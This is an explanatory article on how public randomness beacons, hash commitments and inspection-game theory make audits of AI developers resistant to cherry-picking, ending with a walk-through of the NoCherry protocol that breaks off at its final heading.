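# Public randomness and verified commitments in audits of AI developers

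## What is a randomised audit, and what do commitments and public randomness add?

A randomised audit is an inspection in which chance decides what the auditor examines. The auditor looks at part of a large body of material and draws a conclusion about the whole, as a tax office does when it examines a few returns out of millions. In an audit of an AI developer, the company that builds a model, the material may be training logs, test questions, records of safety incidents or answers from a deployed model. The auditor is an outside party who checks the developer's claims about the full set of items, called the population. Regulators, customers and other relying parties use the result without having taken part in the audit.

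Auditors sample partly because they cannot check everything: there are too many records to read, rerunning a whole training run takes roughly the computing power of the original, and no list of tests covers every input that a model might receive. They also sample because some data is confidential. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) starts from private benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that their owner keeps secret. Published questions can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of secret ones. The usual compromise is to disclose a sample, although whoever holds the data gains if the sample looks better than the rest.

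Suppose a developer holds 1,000 records, and 10 of them hide a violation, such as a safety test that staff skipped but logged as passed. The auditor may open 100. If every set of 100 records is equally likely to be chosen, the detection probability, which is the chance that the sample contains at least one bad record, is about 65%, as Karamuk and colleagues report for the same numbers. The developer passes in the other 35% of cases. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad record on reading it.

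If the developer picks the sample, it can open 100 of its 990 clean records, and the probability of detection falls to zero. This also hurts an honest developer, because its clean sample looks exactly like a dishonest developer's.

If the auditor picks records at random but in private, it can rely on the 65% figure, but a relying party cannot know that the figure holds. It did not see the selection, and an auditor that wants to keep the developer as a client could have chosen harmless records and called them random. The developer, in turn, could complain that a hostile auditor chose records likely to reveal problems. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both concerns in its case for public randomness: auditors cannot bias the selection, the audited party cannot know it in advance, and neither can plausibly accuse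 the other of having done so.

Selecting records fairly does little good if the audited party can alter them afterwards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described such a case in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists showing which of the firm's audits its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, planned to inspect. They then oversaw a programme to review and revise work papers for audits on which KPMG had already reported, so that inspectors would find fewer deficiencies. KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams. If KPMG had lodged a tamper-evident fingerprint of each work paper when it issued the audit report, inspectors could have detected later changes, and the stolen lists would have been much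 less useful.

### Fixing the records

These fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces a 256-bit hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

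A plain hash does not keep its input secret, however. If a record can only read "test 47 passed" or "test 47 failed", an outsider can hash both sentences and see which one matches. The remedy is to add a long random string, the salt, before hashing and to keep the salt private. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a customer has outsourced, the provider draws a fresh 256-bit salt for each training step and publishes

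*cᵢ* = BLAKE3(*Bᵢ* ∥ *ωᵢ*)

Here *Bᵢ* is the record of step *i*, *ωᵢ* is its salt, ∥ joins the two strings end to end, and BLAKE3 is another hash function. The published value *cᵢ* is a commitment. To open it, the provider hands over the record and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *cᵢ*.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires a commitment to be binding and hiding. Binding means that no feasible computation can open the commitment to two different contents, which the auditor needs in order to rule out a KPMG-style revision. Hiding means that the published value reveals nothing about the contents. The developer needs this because otherwise committing to its records would reveal them.

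A commitment locks in whatever the developer put into it, including a record of a test that never took place. A valid hash does not certify that the provider did the work, so the auditor in *ReplayAudit* reruns selected training steps instead of only checking the hashes. A commitment to 1,000 records also does not prove that the developer did not leave others out.

With 1,000 records, the developer can publish a list of 1,000 commitments, as Karamuk and colleagues do in their protocol, at about 67 bytes per item. A Merkle tree is more compact. The developer hashes the commitments in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root, so publishing the root alone commits the developer to every record. To prove later that a record belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level on the way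 up to the root. This takes ten hashes for 1,000 records and twenty for a million.

The developer also signs its commitment so that it cannot disown it later. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An independent server can sign a receipt recording when the commitment arrived, which is important for comparing its timing with that of the draw. Karamuk and colleagues caution that the signature authenticates the server's statement about the time, but the server may still have lied.

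Sometimes opening a committed record reveals too much. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that wants to show an auditor how accurate its claims model is on a given dataset without handing over the model. The company commits to the model and proves that the committed model reaches the stated accuracy. NIST sketches a way to use such proofs in selecting whom to audit. In its example, an anti-corruption office wants to audit officials with a probability proportional to a risk score that depends on private facts such as salary. The office commits to the table of facts, then proves that it computed the scores correctly and that the official it selected is the one determined by the random value, without publishing anyone's salary.

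### What a draw has to offer

The draw is the random value that decides what the auditor examines, together with the resulting selection. The value can come from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a known schedule. The survey *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons*, by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, credits Rabin with first formalising the idea as an ideal service whose values nobody can predict or manipulate. Real beacons approximate that ideal. NIST's beacon design, for example, issues 512 random bits at regular intervals, such as once a minute, with a time stamp and a signature. Each value also links by hash to earlier ones, so the operator cannot change past values undetected, and all of them stay publicly available. The cryptographer Ron Rivest helped motivate the project by pointing out that a public source of randomness could be valuable in auditing voting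 machines.

An audit needs the draw to be unpredictable, meaning that nobody can know or usefully guess the value before it is published. A developer that knew it in advance could arrange its records around it. The draw must also be unbiasable, so that nobody can steer it towards a result they prefer. drand's *Overview*, which introduces a beacon run jointly by a group of independent parties, states this as a requirement that nobody can lead the generator one way or the other. Finally, the draw must be publicly verifiable, so that a relying party can check afterwards where the value came from and that it selects these 100 records. For that last check, as NIST points out, every step after the random value must be deterministic, so the same value and published rule always yield the same sample.

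The first two properties, unpredictability and resistance to bias, are easily confused. Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic treat unpredictability as the baseline in *SoK: Public Randomness* and observe that some proposed beacons are unpredictable but can still be biased. This happens when someone who could not predict a value sees it early and can discard it.

Participants can influence RANDAO, the random value built into the Ethereum blockchain, by withholding their contributions. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, groups them into epochs of 32, and assigns each slot to a participant who may add a block of transactions. Every block also updates the random value: the participant signs the number of the current epoch, hashes the signature and mixes the hash in. Outsiders cannot predict the hash because the signature depends on a private key, but anyone can verify it later because the signature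 is in the block. Only one signature is valid, so the participant cannot choose what to contribute, but it can skip its block. According to *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026), whoever controls the last *k* slots of an epoch can work out in advance the final value that each pattern of adding and skipping blocks would produce, and can choose among 2ᵏ such values, but loses the income from any skipped blocks.

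In the example, an honest draw misses all ten bad records about 35% of the time. A developer that controls the final slot before the audit value has two candidate samples, and the chance that at least one misses all ten is about 57%. With three slots it has eight candidates, and the chance is about 97%. Every check of the published value would still succeed. Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO as a source for their protocol for this reason.

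### Commit, draw, open

Even with a good source of randomness, the audit works only if the steps come in the right order. The developer first publishes commitments to all 1,000 records. A random value generated afterwards determines which 100 are checked. The developer then opens those 100, and the auditor checks each one against its commitment and reads it.

Whatever they sample, the designs all require a public commitment before the random value is known. In NIST's generic procedure, the parties first publish a statement *S* that sets out the selection rule and names a future time. When the beacon value *R* for that time appears, they compute a seed *Z* = Hash(*S* ∥ *R*) and use it to apply the rule. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for verifying AI training, the seed is a hash that combines the Merkle root of the committed training states with public randomness that becomes available only after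 the provider has posted its commitments.

If the draw comes before the commitment, the developer learns which 100 positions the auditor will open before it has fixed which records go in them. Without forging anything, it can number its records so that the ten bad ones fall among the 900 positions that nobody will open, and then commit. The detection probability is then zero, even though nobody tampered with the beacon and all the hashes match. The commitment must also come first when the auditor tests a model. Luck and colleagues find that if the developer knows the audit data before it commits to its model, passing the audit is little evidence of how the model will do on fresh data of the same kind.

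Suppose instead that the developer commits properly but opens 100 records before the draw. It chooses all 100 from the 990 clean ones, and every opening is valid. The random value drawn later selects a different 100, but the draw has no effect unless the developer must open those too.

In the remaining swap, the opening comes first and the commitment last. The developer hands over 100 clean records, the draw selects 100 positions, and the developer then publishes a list of commitments that places the records it has already shown at those positions. An outsider who sees only the finished file finds a commitment, a genuine beacon value and 100 matching records. The file does not show the order in which these were produced, so the time of the commitment needs separate evidence, such as signed receipts from independent servers.

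Even if a developer commits to its records before the random draw, it can still refuse to open a bad record that is selected, or say that the file is lost. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor count every selected record without a valid opening as a failure. If the auditor left such records out, the developer could withhold any bad records that were selected and pass the audit on the rest.

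## Why do random checks deter, and why must the auditor's promise to randomise be verifiable?

An audit can find bad records and also deter a developer from creating them, because a developer deciding whether to log a skipped test as passed does not know whether the auditor will check. Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to enforce a rule that the other side would gain from breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

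### The inspection game

Suppose that each month the developer decides whether to comply or violate, and the auditor decides, without knowing the developer's choice, whether to inspect. An undetected violation gains the developer *g*. If the auditor catches it, the developer loses *s* instead. An inspection costs the auditor *c*, and catching a violation is worth *b* to it, because it averts harm for which it would otherwise have to answer. Assume for now that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. With *g* = 1, *s* = 9, *c* = 1 and *b* = 20, the payoffs are:

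| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects | auditor −1, developer 0 | auditor −1, developer −9 |
| Auditor does not inspect | auditor 0, developer 0 | auditor −20, developer 1 |

If the auditor inspects with probability *p*, a violation brings the developer (1 − *p*)*g* − *ps* on average, while compliance brings 0. Violating therefore pays only as long as *p* is below

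*p*\* = *g*/(*g* + *s*)

This is the deterrence threshold, and here it is 1/10.

Opening 100 of 1,000 records also gives a 10% chance of catching a single bad one, so a developer with one record to falsify would break even on average. If the developer falsifies ten, and the gain grows with the number of records but the sanction stays at 9, it gains 10 with a probability of about 35% and loses 9 with a probability of about 65%, an average loss of about 2.4. A sample of this size therefore deters large-scale falsification more easily than an isolated case.

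The threshold shows what rate would deter, but the auditor also has to be willing to inspect at that rate. If it expects developers to comply, each inspection wastes 1, so it stops inspecting. Developers then violate, which makes inspections worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own, has both sides choosing at random. The auditor inspects in 10% of months, which leaves the developer indifferent. The developer violates with the probability *q* that leaves the auditor indifferent, so that the expected benefit of an inspection, *qb*, equals its cost *c*:

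*q* = *c*/*b* = 1/20

Violations therefore continue in 5% of months. Over 1,000 months, developers commit 50 violations, of which the auditor catches 5 and misses 45. The auditor spends 100 on inspections and suffers 900 in harm.

A larger sanction does not reduce this violation rate, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs. With *s* = 99, the threshold falls to 1%, so the auditor inspects in only 1% of months and the violation rate stays at 5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for a game between a solver and an auditor, and identifies it as the "paradox of penalties" described in older literature. In the laboratory experiments that the paper cites, people followed the theory only partly. Higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders also reacted to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

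### Committing to a rate

The auditor does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate before the developer chooses. If it commits to 11%, a violation brings the developer 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9 = −0.10 on average, so the developer complies. Over 1,000 months, the auditor spends 110 on inspections and suffers no harm, whereas without commitment it lost 1,000.

Von Stengel calls this inspector leadership and traces it to Michael Maschler's 1966 work. Maschler observed that if an inspector commits to essentially the same inspection probabilities as in the game without commitment, the other side complies for as long as the inspector has inspections left. The result depends on the inspector preferring compliance to a caught violation. Inspection models usually assume this preference, on the grounds that a caught violation means the inspection regime has failed to deter.

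With commitment, a larger sanction does help. At *s* = 99, a rate just over 1% is enough, and the auditor's costs fall by about nine-tenths. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In their model, an agency commits to audit probabilities for different kinds of claim, as a benefits office might, and the claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. Higher penalties or cheaper audits never make the agency worse off. They also find that, under their assumptions, an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the claims. This favours publishing the rates, since an auditor loses no useful flexibility by fixing them in advance.

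The inspection rate needs to be somewhat above the threshold. At exactly 10%, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating, and theorists often assume that it then does what the auditor prefers. If it violates instead, the auditor's average loss jumps from 0.1 to 18.1 a month. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this fragility is typical. For almost all payoffs, if the best commitment involves randomising, the other side has another reply that is equally good for itself but leaves the committed party worse off. Under the pessimistic assumption that an indifferent developer violates, the inspection game has no best rate, because 10% fails and, for any rate above 10%, a slightly lower one still deters with fewer inspections. Das and colleagues prove that an exact optimum can fail to exist in their model too. In practice, the auditor has to decide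 how large a margin to keep in case it has misjudged *g* and *s*.

That margin should reflect the most the developer could gain from a violation. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks that pay independent operators to provide services. In his model, an operator's gain from cheating varies with conditions that only it can see, and the penalty has to deter cheating under all of them. Suppose that an AI developer gains 0.5 from a violation in nine months out of ten and 5.5 in the other month, just before a product launch. The average gain is 1, which suggests a threshold of 10%, but the threshold in the launch month is 5.5/14.5, or about 38%. A developer facing an 11% rate would therefore still violate in the launch month.

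Qazi also measures detection as the difference between a cheating operator's chance of failing an audit and an honest operator's. If cheating does not raise the chance of failing, no penalty that depends only on passing or failing can deter it.

Von Stengel's main model shows another problem if the auditor has a fixed number of inspections and the developer can count them. With one inspection a year, a gain of 1 from a violation and a sanction of 9, his formulas give an inspection probability of 1/21 in each of the first eleven months and 10/21 in December. The auditor holds back because the developer is free to violate once the inspection has taken place. Even under this optimal plan, a developer that intends a single violation can expect to gain 11/21, or about 0.52, by waiting for the inspection and violating afterwards if any months are left. An independent draw each month at 11% uses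 1.32 inspections a year on average, and the developer never knows that a coming month is free of inspection. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could specify an overall frequency, with a public randomisation device, rather than a fixed number of inspections.

### Making a skipped inspection visible

Once every developer complies, each inspection lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor would rather skip it. The developer can work this out, and an announcement alone does not solve the problem. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that if a player merely says she will take an action that won't be in her interest when the time comes, she has an incentive to back out, and the other player expects this and ignores the statement.

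Reputation can sometimes replace a binding promise. Game theorists who design patrol schedules for airports and ports usually assume that attackers can watch the patrols for a while and learn how often they come. In a second paper, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), Conitzer considers outsiders who see only part of what the defender does. The defender can build a reputation for how often it takes actions that outsiders can tell apart. Among actions that look the same to them, it will take whichever suits it best, and others will expect it to. If all its actions look the same, the only equilibria are those of the game without commitment.

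When an auditor randomises in private, a customer who sees no inspection in a given month cannot tell whether the auditor's random number fell outside the 11% that triggers a visit or the auditor ignored it. Counting visits is a slow way to detect cheating, since an honest auditor with an 11% monthly rate would make no visit to a given developer in about 25% of years. Counting would also miss an auditor that keeps to 11% overall but always visits the developers that are easiest to inspect or least likely to complain.

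The auditor can remove the ambiguity by publishing its inspection rate and making the draw public. It could announce that, after each month ends, it will hash a named beacon value together with each developer's name, read the result as a number between 0 and 1, and inspect every developer whose number is below 0.11. Anyone can then compute the list. If a developer is on it and no inspection report appears, a relying party knows from this one case that the auditor broke its promise. The relying party can also check that the rate is 11%, because the rule includes the 0.11 threshold.

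Making skipped inspections visible helps keep the auditor to its promise only if skipping has consequences. Suppose that after one visible skip developers never trust the auditor again, and play returns to the equilibrium in which the auditor loses 1 a month on average. The auditor then saves 1 now by skipping but gives up 0.89 in every later month, the difference between losing 1 and losing 0.11. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the auditor values next month's payoff at more than about 53% of this month's. Models of repeated games often include a public randomisation device for a related reason. When players base their random choices on a shared random value, everyone can see whether each player followed the plan. With private randomisation, the others would have to infer a breach from a long run of outcomes.

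Software can sometimes impose a penalty automatically, so that punishment doesn't depend on anyone finding it worthwhile. In Qazi's networks, a published program takes part of an operator's deposit after a failed check. But automating the penalty doesn't make the checks reliable. Qazi notes that Filecoin and Helium, deployed networks for storage and wireless coverage, have both suffered substantial attacks by operators who faked their location or bought their own services. In audits of an AI developer, a program could compute the inspection list and even withhold a deposit, but people would still have to do much of the inspecting.

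#### Diligence

A public draw proves that an inspection was due, and a report proves that the auditor claims to have done it, but neither shows that the auditor looked carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and about 0.69 over three annual audits. In the inspection game, an auditor who recognises only half of all violations has to inspect with a probability of over 20% to deter as well as one who recognises every violation and inspects with a probability of just over 10%.

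Conitzer's analysis suggests that public draws may shift the auditor's temptation from skipping inspections to doing them badly. Outsiders cannot tell a careful inspection that finds nothing from a cursory one. When developers comply, the cursory inspection costs less and gives the same result, so an auditor that cares only about its costs will choose it. Developers then have reason to violate again. In randomly generated games, Conitzer found that most of the value of commitment came from letting outsiders distinguish just two groups of actions. But he also constructed games in which hiding the difference between any two actions destroys nearly all of that value, and an inspection game with undetectable shirking is close to that case.

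One remedy is to have a second auditor redo part of the work. This is easier if the developer committed to its records beforehand, because the second auditor can then examine exactly what the first one saw. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites earlier research on a related solution, in which the party that cannot commit delegates monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards. Delegation can restore commitment, but the supervisor and the inspected party could then collude.

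### Draws before and after the developer acts

The published rate deters only if the developer acts before it learns the result of the draw. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a random choice from choosing at random which action to commit to. In the second case, the other player sees the outcome before moving. If the auditor published its list at the start of the month, the 11% of developers on the list would comply and the other 89% would violate. A leak of the list would have the same effect.

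A public random value can also serve as a signal that both sides see in advance, without binding the auditor to anything. Correlated equilibrium covers such arrangements. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only its own action, and the arrangement is stable if each player does best by following the advice. In some games, both players do better this way than in any Nash equilibrium.

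It does not help in the inspection game. Write *IC* for the probability that the mediator recommends inspection and compliance, *IV* for inspection and violation, and *NC* and *NV* for the same two cases without inspection. Stability requires four conditions:

- An auditor told to inspect gains 19 if there is a violation and loses 1 if there is none, so it follows the advice only if 19 *IV* ≥ *IC*.
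- An auditor told not to inspect stays away only if *NC* ≥ 19 *NV*.
- A developer told to comply would gain 1 by violating if the auditor stays away and lose 9 if it comes, so 9 *IC* ≥ *NC*.
- A developer told to violate does so only if *NV* ≥ 9 *IV*.

Together these form a circle:

*NC* ≥ 19 *NV* ≥ 171 *IV* ≥ 9 *IC* ≥ *NC*

Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, every inequality must be an equality. The four probabilities add up to 1, which gives *NC* = 85.5%, *NV* = 4.5%, *IC* = 9.5% and *IV* = 0.5%. These are the probabilities when the auditor inspects 10% of the time and the developer independently violates 5% of the time, so the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. After both sides have seen a public signal, they face the same game with the same incentives, so a beacon adds nothing unless the auditor is bound to act on its value.

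#### Random crackdowns

Announcing in advance which developers might be inspected can help if the auditor is bound to the rule but has too few inspections to deter everyone. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the auditor can afford to inspect only 5% of developers each month. If it spreads the inspections evenly, a violation brings a developer 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 on average, and every developer violates. The auditor can instead publicly draw half of the developers at the start of the month and announce that it will inspect 10% of this group and no one else. After the month ends, a second draw decides which members of the group it inspects. The number of inspections is the same, but half of the developers now comply (slightly fewer if the auditor adds a safety margin).

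The first draw has to be public, because developers who did not know which group they were in would each face a 5% chance of inspection and would violate. The second draw has to remain unpredictable until developers have acted. The auditor also has to be able to shift inspections saved on one group to the other, which is why the earlier result about signals does not apply.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd developed this argument in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) to explain why police concentrate enforcement on arbitrary times or places and announce it. They found support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding. However, developers outside the group know that they are safe for the month. Concentration can also backfire when developers differ in how likely an inspection must be to deter them. If a 4% chance deters three-quarters of them, giving every developer a 5% chance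 deters three-quarters, while using the same budget to give half of them a 10% chance deters only half. When the budget is large enough to deter everyone if spread evenly, announcing groups in advance only gives developers outside the group an opportunity to violate.

### An auditor with other aims

Commitment gives the auditor more power, but whether this improves compliance depends on what the auditor wants. Suppose it earns 20 for every violation it catches and loses nothing for those it misses. Without commitment, the equilibrium is the same as before, with violations in 5% of months. If this auditor can commit, it will choose a checking rate just below 10%. Developers will then violate in 100% of months, and the auditor will earn about 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 a month from each. At 11% they would comply, and the auditor would pay for checks without catching any violations.

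Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, find a milder version of this conflict in a game-theoretic model of AI compliance audits. When people ask a company to delete their personal data, the company is supposed to remove the influence of that data from its trained models, which is called machine unlearning. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data's influence, and the auditor chooses how many statistical tests to run. A single failed test leads to a fine and compulsory removal.

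Lin and colleagues compare an auditor that keeps the number of tests secret with one that announces it. A secret number cannot influence the company's decision, so the auditor chooses it only to maximise fines minus costs. Announcing the number lets the auditor influence that decision and always raises its overall payoff, but does not always improve compliance. If the auditor values fines and savings highly enough relative to data removal, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company removes data less thoroughly.

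The simulations use a small classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images, so they are weak evidence of how large the gains would be for large models. The model also assumes that the auditor will run the number of tests it announced, but in practice somebody has to verify this. Even so, the result qualifies the case for disclosure. Publishing a rate makes the auditor's promise checkable, but the rate should be set by someone who bears the harm of violations, such as a regulator, rather than by an auditor funded by fines.

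### Brazil's audit lotteries

The best-known field evidence on publicly drawn audits comes from Brazil, where in 2003 the federal government began to select municipalities by public lottery and audit how they had spent federal funds. Officials held the draws alongside the national lotteries and invited journalists, political parties and civil society groups to watch. Mayors learned the result of the draw only after they had spent the money being audited. The government published the findings.

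*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) used the lottery as a natural experiment. It compared municipalities with the same level of reported corruption, some audited before the 2004 local elections and some afterwards. Where auditors had reported two corrupt violations, publishing the findings before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was stronger where a local radio station could spread the news. This is evidence about *s* in the inspection game, because it shows that voters imposed a real penalty when they heard about the findings.

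*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not, which was possible because some were drawn in more than one lottery. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. According to the paper's statistical model, most of the reduction came from politicians expecting worse consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution.

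These studies measure what happens after a municipality's own audit. The closest evidence on the effect of audit risk alone is *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), by Zamboni and Litschig, which reports an experiment within the same programme. Temporarily raising the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points in randomly chosen municipalities reduced the share of irregular procurement processes by about 15 percentage points. The researchers found no effect on the quality of basic health services or on compliance with the rules of a cash transfer programme.

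None of the three studies compares a public lottery with a secret but equally random selection, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from making the draw public. They also measure only the corruption that auditors found, so officials who learned to hide it better would look more honest in the data. The effects may not be the same size for AI developers, particularly where a failed audit has no legal consequences, because a mayor facing prosecution is in a different position from a company facing a critical report. If a developer can try again after an unfavourable draw, the sanction must be even larger to deter it.

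## How does an audit with a public draw work, step by step?

Brazil's officials drew their lottery in front of invited witnesses, so everyone else had to trust the people in the room. A draw by computer doesn't need witnesses if the list of candidates, the selection rule and the random value are all public, because anyone can repeat the selection and compare the results.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a public draw to fill ten seats on the committee that nominates its leaders. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the procedure. The administrator first publishes a numbered list of volunteers, about 100 at the time, and allows time for disputes over who belongs on it. The administrator then publishes the exact selection rule and names future random events, such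 as a state lottery's draw on a given date. After these events, the administrator publishes the winning numbers and the resulting committee, and people have a week or so to repeat the calculation and object.

In Eastlake's worked example, 25 people volunteer for a committee, and the random events are two lotteries and a day of horse races. The administrator joins the results into one string, adds a counter that starts at 0, and hashes the string. The administrator then reads the hash as a number and divides it by 25, which leaves a remainder of 16. Adding 1 gives 17, so the 17th volunteer gets a seat. For the next seat, the administrator raises the counter to 1, hashes again, and divides by 24, the number of people left. This continues until the committee is full.

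Some of the practical advice carries over to audits. Eastlake recommends lottery numbers because anyone who rigged a state lottery would do it for the prize money, not to get a committee seat. Stock prices have caused trouble because a trading suspension or a change of units can leave two defensible readings, and somebody then has to choose between them. The list must also not change after publication. Deleting one name changes the number by which the administrator divides, which can change every selection, so doubtful names stay on the list and the administrator skips them if they are drawn.

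In a proposed update with the same title, Eastlake (2024) points out that skipping lets a selected person who declines hand the seat to a known successor, because the full order is already public. The update offers an optional fresh draw among the remaining volunteers. An audited developer would have more to gain from swapping a selection for a known successor. If it could have a selected record excused as irrelevant and knew which record came next, it would ask for an excuse whenever the swap helped. The audit rule therefore has to specify in advance what happens when a selected record is unusable, though NIST warns that such failures are hard to foresee when writing the rule.

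NIST's construction hashes the published rule into the seed along with the beacon value. As a result, two audits using the same beacon value get unrelated samples, and a rule edited afterwards no longer reproduces the announced sample. NIST also suggests that the published statement can optionally contain a commitment to a secret, which then goes into the seed. With this addition, even a dishonest beacon operator could not work out what a given value would select.

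A developer cannot publish its records the way the IETF can publish its list of volunteers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) deals with a similar difficulty in the US diversity visa lottery, which allots 50,000 immigrant visas a year among applicants whose names are private. The lottery software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun it and get the same winners. An operator could also have run it repeatedly until it produced the result they wanted, and a computer can try millions of outcomes in minutes.

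Under one proposal for a State Department lottery, the department would publish commitments to the software and the applications, and take all its random choices from one recorded seed that it does not control. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. It is still hard to prove that the operator did not add invented applicants to the list, and audits share this gap.

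### The NoCherry protocol

Karamuk and colleagues combine these elements in a protocol called NoCherry, named after the cherry-picking it is meant to prevent. They assume the audited party will cheat if it can, and support their security claims with sketched arguments, not full proofs. Suppose the developer with 1,000 records uses the protocol.

#### Committing

The developer hashes each record with SHA-256 to get *hᵢ*, draws a 32-byte salt *sᵢ*, and computes

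*cᵢ* = SHA-256(*tag* ∥ *sᵢ* ∥ *hᵢ*)

The tag is a fixed label that separates these hashes from others in the protocol. Binding depends on the strength of SHA-256, and hiding depends on the salts staying secret until opening. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, an older draft, used unsalted hashes, so it did not hide guessable records.

The developer puts the 1,000 values into one document, along with the sampling rate, the selection method, the beacon it will use and the number of a beacon round (explained below), and signs it. The hash of the signed contents, *h_c*, identifies the commitment throughout the audit. The signature has to cover the rate and the method as well as the records, because a developer that could decide after the draw whether to open 10% or 5% could pick whichever sample it preferred.

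#### Registering

The developer sends the document to several servers run by independent organisations. Each server checks the signature, logs the time of arrival by its own clock, and attests that the document existed before the draw. The servers have no access to the unopened records.

Since a server may report a false time, the relying party decides beforehand which servers it requires and rejects the audit unless all of them have signed. To backdate a commitment, the developer would have to corrupt every one. This assumes that at least one required server reports the time correctly, from a clock within one second of the beacon's schedule.

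The older draft required only one server to accept a commitment and put possible backdating at no more than about three seconds. The later analysis by Karamuk and colleagues does not rely on this limit, because a dishonest server can record whatever time the developer needs. If every server's receipt is required, however, a single offline server can block an honest audit.

The servers must also all use the same random value. The protocol uses drand, the jointly run beacon, which publishes a new value (called a round) every three seconds. If each server used the first value published after it received the commitment, two servers that received it just before and just after a new round would select different samples. The developer could then present whichever sample it preferred.

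The developer writes the number of the current round *a*, called the anchor, in the signed document, and every server must use round *a* + 2. Suppose round *a* falls at 12:00:00 and round *a* + 2 at 12:00:06. A server accepts the commitment only if its clock reads at least 11:59:59 and less than 12:00:05. The lower limit stops the developer from naming a round far in the future and keeping the server waiting. Only the upper limit matters for security, and it is set one second before round *a* + 2 in case a server's clock runs slow. Once that limit has passed, the server must refuse the commitment and may not use another round instead.

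The draw uses round *a* + 2 instead of *a* + 1 to give the developer time to reach every server after signing. A developer that signs at 12:00:01 has four seconds, and one that signs just before the next tick has two. With round *a* + 1 and the same margin, a developer that signs in the last second of a round would already be too late.

#### Drawing

At 12:00:06 the beacon publishes a 32-byte value *ρ*. The servers use *ρ* as the key for HMAC-SHA256, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into output that looks random to anyone without the key. Nobody can compute the output before the beacon publishes *ρ*.

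In per-item mode, each record gets its own number:

*vᵢ* = first 64 bits of HMAC(*ρ*, *tag* ∥ *h_c* ∥ *cᵢ*)

The record is selected if *vᵢ* is below 10% of 2⁶⁴. Each record is selected independently, so the sample size averages 100 but usually falls between about 80 and 120. This mode suits a developer that commits records one at a time as they arise.

In batch mode, the servers compute a single seed from *ρ* and *h_c* and use it to shuffle the list until they have drawn exactly 100 records. To pick one of 1,000 positions, they divide a 64-bit number by 1,000 and take the remainder. Because 2⁶⁴ is not a multiple of 1,000, some remainders would come up very slightly more often, so the servers discard the few numbers that cause the imbalance and draw again.

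Both modes include *h_c*, for the same reason that NIST includes its statement. In the older draft, the batch seed was only the beacon value, so all developers who committed the same number of records in the same round would have had to open the same positions.

Every server and every later checker must get the same 100 records. According to its documentation, NoCherry builds the draw from HMAC because the random number generators built into different programming languages give different outputs from the same seed.

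Not every sample can be drawn, because a 256-bit value can lead to at most 2²⁵⁶ of the roughly 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 records from 1,000. The draw relies on the assumption that no feasible calculation can distinguish HMAC's output from true randomness, provided that the developer fixed the inputs before the key existed. Under that assumption, the developer cannot exploit the missing samples. The draw also relies on there being too few colluding beacon operators to learn *ρ* early.

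#### Opening and checking

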